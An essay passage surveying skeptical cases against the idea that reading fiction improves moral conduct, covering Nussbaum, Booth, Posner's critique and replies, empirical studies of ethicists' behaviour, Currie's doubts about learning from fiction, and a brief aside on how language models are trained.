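# Skeptical cases against reading fiction as a route to better conduct

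## How fiction is supposed to improve conduct

Ethical criticism is the practice of judging works of literature by their moral content or their effect on readers' character. Many ethical critics also believe that people who read good novels come to treat others better. Gregory recounts in *Redefining Ethical Criticism* (2010) that critics from Plato to the Victorians usually started from the morality of a work, and that academic critics in Britain and America stopped doing so during the twentieth century. When the Chicago critic Wayne Booth ended a technical study of narration in 1961 with a chapter on its morality, other critics repeatedly attacked that chapter, mostly on the ground that art and morality are separate. Interest in ethics returned from about the 1980s, with what Danilovich (2024) calls the "ethical turn" in Anglo-American literary studies.

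The strongest versions of the belief that fiction improves conduct are in Booth's *The Company We Keep*, from the end of the 1980s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Love's Knowledge* (1990) and *Poetic Justice* (1995). Neither writer thinks novels work by delivering a moral at the end, as a fable does.

### Practice in moral perception

Nussbaum starts from a view of ethics that she takes from Aristotle. On this view, there are many kinds of value and no single scale that measures them all, good decisions depend on noticing the particulars of a situation, and emotions help people notice them. A treatise can state this view but gives readers little practice in noticing. Nussbaum looks for that practice in fiction, above all in the late novels of Henry James.

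Nussbaum's main example in *Literature and Ethical Theory* (2003) is Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*. Maggie Verver, a rich young American, discovers that her husband is having an affair with her friend Charlotte, who has married Maggie's father. Maggie has nothing to tell her which details matter or how to read the people around her, and Nussbaum compares her to an actress who must improvise her part and to an acrobat on a high wire. James's sentences are long and evasive, so the reader has to do some of the same work, guessing what a silence means and then revising the guess. When Maggie closes her eyes instead of watching her husband's discomfort, Nussbaum counts this as mercy, a recognition that love sometimes requires us not to see too much.

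Nussbaum holds that reading of this sort is already moral activity, because the text "does not simply represent ethical deliberation, it incites it". We are biased in our own affairs because we have something to gain or lose. A reader has no stake in Maggie's marriage, and so can practice astuteness and mercy more easily there before attempting them in life. How much of this practice carries over is an empirical question, though, and a close reading of James cannot settle it.

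Nussbaum also limits the claim more than her critics sometimes allow. She makes it about a few works she loves and others that share their relevant properties, not about "literature" as such. She thinks some fiction does harm, and for every reader whom Faulkner or Dickens brings to embrace the mentally handicapped, she expects dozens to pick up crude stereotypes of them from other books. Readers also tend to favour characters like themselves. She therefore wants ethical theory to help readers choose books and criticise the ones they love. An example of a wicked novel does not refute her position, but that position is also much weaker than the claim that reading novels makes people better.

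### Sympathy and public judgment

*Poetic Justice* extends the case to judges and officials. The law professor Robin West, a friendly critic, gives the fullest account of its argument in *Law and Fancy* (1997). She explains that Nussbaum uses "fancy" to mean the ability to imagine another person's life from the inside. On Nussbaum's account, readers of realistic novels come to care about the characters' plans and fates, and caring about those of real people is a large part of morality. Reading such novels with sympathy therefore trains readers for moral life as well as reminding them of it.

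People also learn from sympathy. In an example West borrows from Adam Smith, an onlooker winces when she sees a stick strike someone's shin, and from wincing she learns something about how bad the blow is. A judge who has never suffered violence from a parent or sexual harassment has to imagine those experiences before she can weigh them.

Nussbaum's favourite case is Sissy Jupe, the schoolgirl in Dickens's *Hard Times*. Her teacher tells her that of a hundred thousand people who went to sea only five hundred drowned, and expects her to admire the low percentage. Sissy answers that the percentage is nothing to the relations and friends of the dead. Nussbaum agrees that a figure means little to someone with no sense of what a death is. She still accepts economic models, and a low risk of death in exchange for large social gains. She writes that the emotions "do not tell us how to solve these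 problems" but keep our attention on them. *Martha Nussbaum, Poets’ Defender*, a review in First Things, quotes her warning that the function of emotions in ethical reasoning "must be carefully circumscribed".

West separates two claims that readers of Nussbaum can easily confuse. The modest claim is that a novel's content can change its readers, as when a comfortable reader of Dickens learns how the working poor live and so comes to care about them. Even the legal scholar and judge Richard Posner, the most hostile of the critics, grants something close to this. In *Against Ethical Criticism* (1997), he allows that novels carry ideas and information "often with great power", and mentions the belief that Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* incited federal regulation of food processing. The more ambitious claim is that reading novels strengthens the general capacity for sympathy, so that it extends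 to people whom no novel describes. West thinks that Nussbaum succeeds in making this second claim but makes hardly any progress towards proving it.

### The company of books

Booth's case rests on comparing reading to friendship. A reader infers from the choices made in a book what sort of person is telling the story, and critics call this inferred personality the implied author. Booth sees the implied author as a would-be friend who urges on us a particular "pattern of desires", a phrase Maitzen (2006) quotes in *Martha Nussbaum and the Moral Life of Middlemarch*. The reader spends hours in this company, hoping for some outcomes and dreading others. Donley (1998) writes in an annotation of *The Company We Keep* that each encounter brings together the character of the teller and the character of the listener, and that reading changes us. Booth therefore concludes that we should require of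 books what we require of friends, according to the summary in The Christian Science Monitor's *Good Friends, Great Books*.

We pick up tastes and standards from friends without instruction, and if books influence us in the same way, a novel might affect a reader who could not name a lesson in it. Posner reports that both Booth and Nussbaum consider the effect complex and uncertain, yet surely not unimportant. By the same comparison, a book can be a bad influence, as a friend can. Booth became aware of the misogyny in Rabelais through feminism, and came to enjoy Rabelais less.

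The comparison between books and friends has two weaknesses. Unlike a book, a friend notices when we behave badly and may say so. People also choose both their friends and their books, so a gentle person who reads humane novels may have been gentle before she read them.

Booth is also interested in more than conduct. He uses "ethics" in its root sense, which the Unglue.it description of his book extends to any effect on the "total character or quality" of tellers and listeners. He first asks what sort of life a reader leads during the hours of reading, while "not ignoring the consequences for conduct", as the ValoreBooks description puts it. Proof that novels never change behaviour would not undermine that first inquiry.

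### The four steps

For reading to improve conduct in the way that Nussbaum and Booth suggest, four things have to be true:

1. The works contain something morally worth acquiring.
2. Readers acquire it reliably.
3. What they acquire moves them to act.
4. The acts are better for it.

The "something" in the first step need not be a doctrine. Levine, summarising a 2000 article by the philosopher Noël Carroll, notes the complaint that the moral propositions in great novels are usually stale. On this view, if the point of *Emma* is that we should not use people merely as means, Kant said so more clearly. Carroll replies that there are other kinds of knowledge. Even if a novel offers little new knowledge *that* something is so, it may give the reader practice in *how* to perceive people, or a sense of *what it is like* to be in a certain position.

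Posner mainly attacks the first step. He thinks the books said to improve readers are a skewed sample of literature, and that the classics as a whole contain plenty of cruelty and prejudice. (Nussbaum and Booth both wrote replies.) He also argues that even if novels did teach us to understand people, understanding them does not make us good. "Great demagogues understand people all too well," he writes, and they use that understanding for their own ends.

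The philosopher Gregory Currie questions the second step, doubting that readers learn from fiction as dependably as they suppose. The literary scholar Suzanne Keen disputes the third. She accepts that readers feel with characters, which she calls narrative empathy, but argues that the feeling rarely leads to altruistic action. The psychologist Paul Bloom disputes the fourth. He thinks empathy does move people but is a biased guide to whom they should help.

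People who share much of Nussbaum's outlook raise some of the same doubts. Maitzen, who worries about the third step, endorses Nussbaum's theory of literary form but rejects her choice of James. Ethics requires decisions, she argues, and perception as fine as Maggie Verver's risks "inertia or paralysis". She would rather learn from the narrator of George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who is willing to judge. West worries about the fourth step, because sympathy may overcommit us to the one sufferer we can picture and distance us from a larger number we cannot. She thinks the cold rule that everyone counts equally is a better corrective for a reader who is already warm-hearted.

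Each step depends on the one before it, so if any step fails completely, the claim about conduct fails too. Even if the claim is true, the effect may be small, because partial failures compound. Suppose that half of a novel's readers gained what it had to offer, half of those acted on it, and nine in ten of them acted better as a result. Fewer than a quarter of the readers would then behave better.

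### Feeling, understanding, caring and doing

In ordinary speech, "empathy" can mean several things. Three people might read a scene in a novel where a mother hears that her son has drowned and goes on folding his shirts. The first reader feels grief. This is affective empathy, feeling what one thinks another person feels, and it is what Bloom means by "empathy". The second feels little, but works out that the mother keeps folding because stopping would mean admitting that her son is dead. This is cognitive empathy, working out what another person thinks or feels without necessarily sharing it, which psychologists also call theory of mind. The third wants somebody to come and sit with the mother. He has compassion, which means that he cares about her welfare and wants to help, whether or not he shares her grief. One reader can have all three responses at once, but a confidence trickster needs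 only cognitive empathy to deceive people.

None of them is conduct, which is what a person does. If the third reader's neighbour loses a son, the reader's conduct is visiting her or staying away. He may feel sorry for her, know that the bereaved often want company, and speak well on the subject in a seminar, yet never visit. Posner stresses the gap between talk and action in particular, saying that there is "no evidence that talking about ethical issues improves ethical performance".

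West gives an example from her own life of how hard it is to trace a feeling to its source. One summer she read Christopher Tilghman's novel *Mason's Retreat*, in which a boy drowns in the Chesapeake Bay in a boat he has built. That same summer she read a newspaper report of two children who drowned in the bay on a canoe trip with their uncle. She teared up at the novel and cried inconsolably at the report. She doubts that novels had trained her to respond to the report as she did. She thinks it likelier that both reactions came from being a mother of young children, from her fear of large bodies of water, and from a loving childhood. This is one woman's introspection, but it points to a serious difficulty in comparing readers with non-readers, since the same upbringing might produce both tears over fiction and kindness to neighbours.

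### What would count as evidence

West says that the connection between reading and moral sensitivity needs to be "argued or shown, rather than simply asserted", though she does not deny that it exists. Posner often goes further. His first thesis is that immersion in literature "does not make us better citizens or better people". A skeptic like West points to a lack of evidence, and a few sound experiments that found a benefit could satisfy her. Posner's thesis needs evidence of its own, ideally from studies that find no benefit despite being large enough to detect a worthwhile one. A small study that finds nothing gives it little support, because such a study could easily miss a real but modest effect. Posner moves between the two positions, and makes both charges when he calls the idea that literary discussion makes people moral "unproven and implausible".

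Carroll points out, in Levine's summary, that people have long discussed the ethical meaning of a work apart from its effects on any audience. That is a fair defence of ethical criticism, but it does not support the claim that fiction improves conduct.

Researchers measure the size of a benefit with a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose that people who have just read a story average 26 points on a test, a comparison group averages 24, and the standard deviation is 8. The effect size is 2 divided by 8, or 0.25. Because the division removes the units, researchers can compare this result with one from a study of how many coins people gave to charity, although that does not make the two outcomes equally important. An effect size of 0.25 is not large.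 If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader would outscore a randomly chosen non-reader about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

### How developers train a language model

The same questions arise for language models, computer programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of writing, which can include novels. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next piece, often a word or part of a word, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the writer's actual text more probable. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts or tasks.

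A model's conduct consists of the answers it gives and any actions it takes through other software. Researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on stories and an identical copy on something else, then compare what the two copies do. Human readers differ in upbringing and in what they have already read, so researchers who study them have to rely on random assignment to even out such differences.

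## Whether literature makes people better: Posner's case

Posner aimed *Against Ethical Criticism* at lawyers as much as at critics. By the 1990s a "law and literature" movement in American law schools was recommending novels to lawyers and judges, and some of its members expected a great deal from them. Posner quotes a 1993 book in which Robin West wrote that literature "makes us better people", though she later asked for proof. He also reports that the legal scholar Richard Weisberg treats novels as a defense against another Holocaust. Posner was a federal appeals judge and, like Nussbaum, taught at the University of Chicago. He thanks her and Booth for comments on his draft. The journal *Philosophy and Literature* published his essay in 1997, and their replies and his rejoinder in 1998.

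He defends three theses:

1. Immersion in literature does not make us better citizens or better people.
2. Offensive moral views do not spoil a work of literature, and admirable views do not redeem a mediocre one.
3. An author's moral character and opinions should not affect how we value the work.

A reader can accept some of Posner's claims and reject others. The philosopher Berys Gaut holds that a cruel attitude in a novel makes it, to that extent, a worse novel. Carroll makes the more cautious claim that a moral flaw is sometimes also an artistic flaw. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art* illustrates Carroll's view with the Nazi propaganda film *Triumph of the Will*, whose glorification of Hitler prevents a decent audience from fully engaging with it. If Gaut or Carroll is right, Posner is wrong about artistic value, but he could still be right about conduct,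 because a cruel attitude might make a novel worse as art without making anyone who reads it cruel.

Posner thinks the dangers of literature for conduct are as overrated as its benefits. He accepts Booth's comparison of books to friends, but points out that many of these friends are evil or irresponsible. He doesn't think there is a big risk that they will lead us astray, and he thinks we are no more likely to improve by befriending the good ones.

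### What Posner concedes: *Uncle Tom's Cabin*

Posner accepts that books can have effects, as his remark about *The Jungle* suggests. He credits Koestler, Orwell and Solzhenitsyn with helping to expose the horrors of communism, and he says that few people doubt the effect of Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) on the campaign against slavery. He also allows that some works might make their readers better, through "the information they convey or the emotional state they induce".

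Stowe's novel could have worked in both ways. She wrote it after Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which required people in free states to help return those who had escaped slavery. Early in the book an enslaved woman, Eliza, learns that her owner has sold her small son to a trader, and she flees with the boy across the breaking ice of the Ohio River. A reader in Boston could learn that the law let an owner sell a child away from its mother, and could also fear for Eliza.

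The historical evidence for the influence of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* is weaker than the book's reputation suggests. By the usual estimate it sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year, but sales do not measure changes of mind, and people who already hated slavery had the most reason to buy it. The enforcement of the Fugitive Slave Act, the fighting in Kansas and the Supreme Court's *Dred Scott* decision came in the same decade, and nobody can separate the novel's effect from theirs. Abraham Lincoln supposedly greeted Stowe as the little woman who had started the great war, but no record of the remark survives from the time. The novel probably changed some minds, but nobody knows how many.

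Posner also doubts that novels are a good means of persuasion, because people can easily dismiss a picture of a social problem as exaggerated when it is fiction. Defenders of slavery said this about Stowe's novel, and in 1853 she published *A Key to Uncle Tom's Cabin*, a collection of laws, court cases and newspaper notices meant to show that her incidents had real counterparts. She needed nonfiction to defend the novel against readers with a motive to reject it. But her opponents probably would not have attacked the book if they had thought it harmless.

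If *Uncle Tom's Cabin* turned readers against slavery and some of them acted on it, then at least one novel has led readers through all four steps from reading to better conduct. Posner can admit this because his thesis concerns immersion in literature generally, and he regards the improving books as a skewed sample. He adds that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* has not survived as literature and now has only historical interest, so it cannot support a defense of reading great novels. A reader it converted had also changed his opinion of only one institution, and may have treated his own servants no better than before.

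### Cultured Germany and quarrelsome professors

Posner first argues that if high culture made people good, cultured people would behave better than others, and he gives cases where they did not. Many people have called Germany the most cultured nation in the world, yet educated Germans served both the Kaiser and Hitler, often with enthusiasm, and Thomas Mann publicly supported the German side in the First World War. Professors of literature know the classics but do not seem to lead better lives than other people, and Posner quotes a critic on their "unbecoming virulence" about one another's failings. Posner, himself a judge, also cites Oliver Wendell Holmes, probably the best-read judge in the history of the Supreme Court, who had read Jane Austen yet wrote the opinion in *Buck v. Bell* that upheld compulsory sterilisation.

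These cases refute the claim that culture is enough to make people decent, and they make Weisberg's hope of a bulwark look very weak. But they don't refute a modest average effect. Suppose half of a country's non-readers would collaborate with a tyranny, and reading novels lowers that to 45 per cent. Among ten million readers, 4.5 million would still collaborate. An observer would see millions of cultured people collaborating, but couldn't detect the half million who refused because of what they had read.

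Detecting an effect of that size would require comparing people who had read different amounts but were otherwise alike. Germany in 1933 differed from its neighbours in many ways besides its literary culture. The professors are a slightly better case because Posner compares them with other people, but he relies on an impression rather than a count. Quarrelsome people may also be more likely to become professors.

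Nussbaum answered in *Exactly and Responsibly* (1998). In passages that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she says that she and Booth are describing what happens between a novel and a mind during reading. They do not claim that this part of life always dominates the rest, or that people who spend more time on novels are more likely to let it dominate. They do think that an ethically good novel will have "a good influence, other things equal", provided the reader is immersed in it and isn't reading as "a painful duty".

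This answers the examples of the Germans and the professors, but it considerably weakens Nussbaum's position. If more hours of reading do not make the good influence more likely to prevail, then heavy readers need not behave any better than light readers, and Nussbaum has given up what most people mean when they say that novels improve us. In *Poetic Justice* she had written that novel-reading "develops moral capacities without which citizens will not succeed" in putting any moral or political theory into practice. If citizens need these capacities, developing them should make some difference to how they behave.

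The condition about immersion is reasonable as long as someone measures immersion separately from conduct. A critic who concludes from a professor's bad behavior that he cannot really have been immersed makes the claim untestable. Psychologists measure absorption in a story by questionnaire, so this problem can be avoided.

### A canon full of approved atrocities

Posner next turns from readers to books, listing cruelties and prejudices that the authors apparently approved of. The *Iliad* has rape, pillage and slavery, the *Oresteia* has misogyny, and Shakespeare and Dickens both wrote antisemitic works. His list also includes bullfighting, snobbery and contempt for people who work for a living. He concludes that "the world of literature is a moral anarchy."

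Nussbaum argued that the novel as a form leans towards equality, because it encourages readers to care about anyone whose story it tells. Posner replies by sorting the best European and American novels into kinds. Some deal with private matters such as adultery and manliness. Others are adventure stories, or defend bourgeois values, or disparage liberty and equality. Austen, Proust and Henry James himself write about a leisured class and barely hint at the people whose labour supports it. Posner thinks these and similar kinds make up "probably a majority" of the best novels. He does not count them, but his examples are enough to show that egalitarian sympathy does not define the form.

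Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. If literature as such improved its readers, the moral outlook of literary works would tend to be good.
2. The outlook of the classics shows no such tendency.
3. So literature as such does not improve its readers.

The first premise assumes that readers absorb the outlook of what they read. Posner contradicts this elsewhere in the essay, where he says that most readers accept obsolete ethics in a book as calmly as they accept obsolete weapons. That would explain how the *Iliad* can still please people who would be horrified to own a slave. If readers do absorb a book's outlook, wicked books harm them and good books help them, so we should choose with care, as Nussbaum and Booth recommend. If they don't, the atrocities are harmless and listing them proves nothing about moral improvement.

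Posner's position is stronger if he takes the second option and holds that the moral content of literature, good or bad, mostly fails to transfer to readers. He can then explain *Uncle Tom's Cabin* as a case where readers took in facts. But this is a claim about how literature affects readers, and listing what is in the books cannot establish it.

In her reply, Nussbaum does not dispute the list but repeats that she is defending only a small group of works, which she selected in advance. Posner regards this selection as a further fault.

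### Novels that already agree with the critic

*Poetic Justice* relies on three social novels. Nussbaum wants readers to learn from Dickens's *Hard Times* that the economic view of human beings is incomplete. She wants them to learn sympathy for closeted homosexuals from E. M. Forster's *Maurice* and for poor black people in the inner city from Richard Wright's *Native Son*.

Posner thinks each of these novels teaches poorly. In *Hard Times*, the schoolmaster and politician Gradgrind treats everyone, even his own children, like strangers haggling in a market. Posner says no responsible social scientist has made that mistake for many years, so the satire refutes a view that has no defenders. Nussbaum insists that the view still dominates much of public life, and Posner answers that she names no policy that suffers from it. He considers *Maurice* the weakest of Forster's novels and full of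 special pleading.

*Native Son* is about Bigger Thomas, a young black man in Chicago who kills a white woman, probably by accident, and later rapes and murders his black girlfriend. The state charges him only with the white woman's death. Nussbaum draws the lesson that social hatred and shame deform the people who suffer them. Posner, a judge writing in 1997, calls this an old lesson that we have learned by heart. But "we" may not include every reader, and the lesson could still be new to an eighteen-year-old.

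His more general complaint is that Nussbaum held her views before reading these three novels and chose them to agree with her, so they illustrate her ethics and cannot have shaped it. If literature itself improved people, he argues, she could have chosen greater works regardless of their politics, such as *Othello* instead of *Native Son*. Hanel and Jansen raise a similar point about *Hard Times* as a set text. They argue that a teacher who assigns it for this purpose reverses the usual direction of fit by choosing the novel to make a particular ethical point.

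This objection works against claims about literature as such, but it has much less force against a claim about chosen books. A doctor also chooses a drug based on what she already believes, and the drug may still cure the patient. Similarly, even if Nussbaum learned nothing new from *Native Son*, one of her law students may have learned a good deal. The objection does show that the moral judgment comes from the person who draws up the reading list. If novels affect readers as Nussbaum supposes, a teacher with vile opinions could choose books by the same method, and they would influence his students too.

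Posner's remedy is to compare works that take different sides, as he thinks critics would if they really saw literature as a source of ethical insight. They would teach *Hard Times* beside Conrad's *Nostromo*, and *Native Son* beside *Prester John*, John Buchan's imperial adventure about an African rising. They might also prefer morally ambivalent works, such as *Othello*. This would be a fairer way to teach, but it might not do more for students' conduct, since a student who has heard both sides may come away undecided.

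### Incompatible readings of *The Golden Bowl*

Nussbaum takes the hard-won tact of Maggie Verver, the wronged wife in *The Golden Bowl*, as a model of moral attention. Posner lists other responses that the novel permits. A reader can side with the adulterers and think it unjust that Charlotte loses to Maggie merely because Maggie is rich. A reader can also see Maggie's husband, the prince, as a gold-digger and Maggie as poor-spirited for keeping him. Maggie's closeness to her father may seem more disturbing than her husband's affair. Some critics read the novel as a grim parody of marriage under capitalism. Nussbaum's own view seems to have shifted. Posner notes that in a 1995 article she criticised Maggie and her father for treating their spouses as "fine antique furniture".

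He argues from this that a guide has to favour some directions over others, and that *The Golden Bowl* does not push readers to settle on one response, so it guides nobody. The argument would be close to decisive against a claim that the novel teaches a lesson, but Nussbaum mainly claims that it gives practice in perceiving people. Disagreement among readers does not rule out such practice. Law students, for example, argue over cases with no agreed answer and may become better lawyers by doing so.

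Joshua Landy, a literary scholar at Stanford, develops the idea of fiction as practice without claiming that it makes readers morally better. In *How to Do Things with Fictions* (2012) he argues that certain works, which he calls formative fictions, train mental skills in readers who are willing to work at them. He thinks, for example, that Plato gives Socrates bad arguments so that readers can exercise their logic by finding the flaws. Landy is as doubtful as Posner that fiction teaches moral lessons. One of his examples is Chaucer's *Nun's Priest's Tale*, in which a fox catches a cockerel by flattering him and the cockerel escapes by tricking the fox into opening his mouth to speak. The cockerel concludes that one should keep one's eyes open, the fox that one should keep quiet, and the narrator that one should beware of flattery. The narrator then invites his listeners to take the moral,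 as if there were only one, but readers tend to take whichever they already believed.

Like Landy, Carroll says that literature can hone skills, but he means ethically relevant ones, such as finer perception and the ability to reflect on moral questions. On Landy's view the skills need not be moral, and a swindler could make good use of clear logic. Landy therefore avoids most of Posner's objections by giving up the conclusion that Posner attacks.

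Both versions face a problem with feedback. People generally improve at a skill when they find out whether they got it right. Nussbaum compares Maggie to an acrobat, but an acrobat who misjudges the wire falls, while nothing corrects a reader who misjudges Maggie. If Posner is right that the incompatible readings can all be valid, there may be no mistake to correct. Readers of Plato are better placed, because whether an argument has a logical flaw doesn't depend on who reads it.

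### Empathy without morals

Posner grants Nussbaum that literature can help us understand people we are unlikely to meet, and that it makes us feel things. Reading *King Lear*, we feel some approximation of what the failing king feels, and also of what the wicked bastard and the evil daughters feel. But Posner says that "empathy is amoral", because people can use their knowledge of others for any purpose, as demagogues do, and because fiction lets us into the minds of murderers and tyrants as readily as those of their victims. He adds that a reader who comes to understand naive and generous characters may become better at manipulating such people in life.

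Posner uses "empathy" here for both understanding what people feel (cognitive empathy) and feeling it with them (affective empathy). The demagogue, like the confidence trickster, needs only cognitive empathy. Affective empathy is harder to turn to bad ends, because a torturer who felt his victim's pain would have a reason to stop. So the demagogue is a good objection to the belief that understanding people makes us kind, but not to the belief that sharing their feelings does. Posner's only argument against the second belief is that it matters whose feelings we share, which is a fair point, since a reader can be thrilled by Macbeth's ambition.

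Even if empathy is amoral, spreading it might do good. Literacy is amoral too, since it helps forgers as well as nurses. The effect depends on what most people want to do with the ability. A husband who wants to comfort his wife but always takes her silence for anger would treat her better if he understood her better, because he already means well. If people like him outnumber swindlers, better understanding would improve conduct on average. Posner gives no reason to think that swindlers are more common, and Nussbaum does not show the reverse.

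Nussbaum agrees with Posner on the main point, writing in her 1998 reply that empathy "is not sufficient to motivate good action". She thinks it is likely to join with compassion in people whose early education taught them concern for others. Dong and Yang summarise her position similarly in *The Debate between Posner and Nussbaum*, saying that empathy may not produce good conduct but can lead a reader to a more responsible judgment.

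This brings Nussbaum close to Posner, who lists genes, parents, friends and religion as the likely causes of good character. She now makes the effect of novels depend on at least one of them. They still disagree about whether a novel adds anything to a good upbringing. Neither addresses Bloom's later charge that empathy is biased and may therefore lead even well-meaning people to help unfairly.

### What the replies leave, and Posner's rejoinder

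According to the encyclopedia, Posner's objections are not good ones because Nussbaum says only that certain novels *can* have good effects. This defense is too generous to her. The claim that a book can improve a reader who was well brought up, pays full attention and has no competing influences is almost impossible to disprove, and it gives us little idea of how reading affects people in general. Nussbaum's own wording, that the influence will be good other things equal, is bolder and more useful. It implies that among similar readers, those who were immersed in an ethically good novel should behave a little better than those who were not.

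Booth's reply, *Why Banning Ethical Criticism Is a Serious Mistake* (1998), defends judging books ethically. Booth had been less guarded than Nussbaum about the effects of reading. Posner quotes *The Company We Keep*, where Booth says that everyone who has read narrative with intense engagement "knows" that it influences behaviour, and that almost everyone would agree that "the instruction often works". Such agreement is weak evidence, because people are often wrong about what changed them, and readers who love books have a motive to believe in their power.

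Booth's practice does not depend on the claim, though, because he also judges the hours of reading for their own sake. Ethical criticism also does not commit anyone to censorship. Posner worries that giving literature the job of producing good citizens invites the state to regulate it. But calling a book immoral is not enough to justify banning it. One would first have to show that it corrupts its readers, and then that the harm outweighs the rights of authors and adult readers.

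Nussbaum also accuses Posner of contradicting himself. He says that literature helps us make sense of our lives and fashion an identity, and she replies that she has been saying this all along. Her point is fair, because she uses "ethical" for anything that bears on how one should live, but it has little to do with conduct. Posner expects some readers to discover through literature that they are not gentle liberals. He imagines one who revels in a stanza by Yeats in praise of fighting. That reader has learned something about how he wants to live, but other people may be worse off as a result.

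Posner answered in *Against Ethical Criticism: Part Two* (1998), which Dong and Yang describe as mostly about art. Posner repeats that books are well or badly written, not moral or immoral, and complains that ethical critics ignore what makes a work literature. He thinks a great writer may be a moral pluralist, and that a work must stay open to many views to become a classic. In his view, attention to social and moral problems damages the pleasure of reading. He also sees no benefit in critics pressing their morals on the public in a society whose members hold different values.

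Most of this supports Posner's theses about artistic value but does not answer Nussbaum's narrowed claim about conduct, because a reader who loses some pleasure by reading for moral insight could still gain the insight. Dong and Yang think the two were really arguing about whether literary critics have the standing to guide public life. On their account, Nussbaum trusts expert readers to lead others, while Posner trusts ordinary readers to understand books for themselves. That would explain why neither did much to settle whether reading fiction improves conduct.

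### Whether discussing ethics changes conduct

Posner considers one more defence of Nussbaum, that novels themselves may do little and the benefit comes from discussing the dilemmas in them. He objects that this makes moral improvement depend on teachers and critics rather than on literature. Teachers and critics, he says, have rarely been moral leaders, and the dilemmas in old books are mostly remote from ours. His main objection is that there is no evidence that talking about ethics improves how people behave. He also claims that moral philosophers, literary critics and their students behave no better than their peers in other fields, but he cites nothing to support this.

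The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust later tested Posner's claim about moral philosophers. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), they surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 philosophers with other specialities and 167 professors from other departments in the United States. They asked about eight matters, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, giving blood, giving to charity and answering students' emails. They checked some of this behaviour directly, for instance by sending the professors emails that appeared to come from students and counting the replies. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any issue.

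The answers about meat show how much conduct can differ from opinion. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

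In 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a replication of the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again the ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, on which they held stricter views and reported behaving accordingly.

These surveys support Posner, with some limits. With about 200 people in each group, a comparison on a single question has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect size of 0.28, but could easily miss one of 0.1 or 0.2. Much of the behaviour was self-reported. People also choose their speciality, so if those who struggle with morality are drawn to ethics, studying it could have improved them only to average. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, in which case getting better at moral argument would not make them aim higher. Finally,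 the subjects were ethics professors, and a survey of literature professors would bear more directly on what Posner says about novels.

Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer avoided the problem of self-selection by running an experiment. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), they assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or, as a control, giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article on the topic, could watch a related video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, from before and after the class.

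Among students who had studied meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the control group it stayed at 52 per cent. The class seems to have prevented about one meat purchase in seven. Opinions changed more than purchases did. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, against 29 per cent of the control group. The same researchers reported a second study in 2023, in which meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of all purchases after a similar class.

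Posner could truthfully say in 1997 that there was no evidence. There is some now, and it comes from till receipts rather than students' reports about themselves. The evidence is narrow because the students changed one habit, about which a teacher had given them a specific argument, and receipts can't show whether they became kinder or more honest. The receipts cover only the minority whose food purchases the researchers could trace. A separate attempt to measure food choices with vouchers found no detectable effect, though few students used the vouchers. None of the students read a novel for the experiment, and the researchers could not tell whether the article, the video or the discussion had made the difference.

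## Whether readers learn anything reliable from fiction: Currie's case

Even if Posner is wrong about the classics and many of them contain something worth learning, readers may still fail to learn it. Gregory Currie, a philosopher at the University of York, raised this doubt in the *Times Literary Supplement* in 2011 and again in the *New York Times* in 2013, where it drew more than five hundred comments, many from upset readers. He gave the full argument in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020). His target is cognitivism about fiction, the view that fiction can give readers knowledge or understanding of the real world.

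Introducing the book in *Book Symposium*, a discussion on the philosophy blog The Junkyard, Currie accepts that fiction can give us reasonable beliefs, skills and sometimes knowledge. But he doubts the more ambitious claims that philosophers and critics make for it, and says they owe us "better arguments, and better evidence". This puts him closer to West, who asked for proof that reading improves people, than to Posner, who denied that it does.

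### Imagining and believing

Currie starts from the idea that fiction invites us to imagine things. A historian who writes that a man smothered his wife wants readers to believe it, whereas Shakespeare wants his audience to imagine that Othello smothered Desdemona. Currie thinks that much of what an audience seems to want and feel is also imaginary. People watching the play seem to want Desdemona to live, yet they would be outraged if a director let her. Currie argues that their desire for her to live is only imaginary, and that they really want the play to end as it does. They feel "quasi-pity" for her, which is fitting if the play represents her as pitiable, whatever is true of any real woman.

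What readers imagine in response to fiction only has to match the story, whereas their beliefs have to match the world. To learn about the world from fiction, they therefore need a reliable way to get from what is true in the story to what is true outside it.

In a review of *Imagining and Knowing*, Peter Lamarque objects that these definitions make learning from fiction seem unlikely before Currie has looked at any evidence. On one reading of Aristotle, tragedy educates our pity. If audiences feel only quasi-pity, Lamarque asks, "who needs to be trained in quasi-pity?" A comparison in Jonathan Gilmore's *Commentary on Fiction* (2022) suggests an answer. A training run is not a race, but it prepares the runner because it works the same heart and muscles. Quasi-pity could likewise train pity if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and Currie's definitions leave open whether they are.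 Gilmore sees some reason to doubt it, because we laugh at things in fiction that would pain us in life and root for characters we would despise if we met them.

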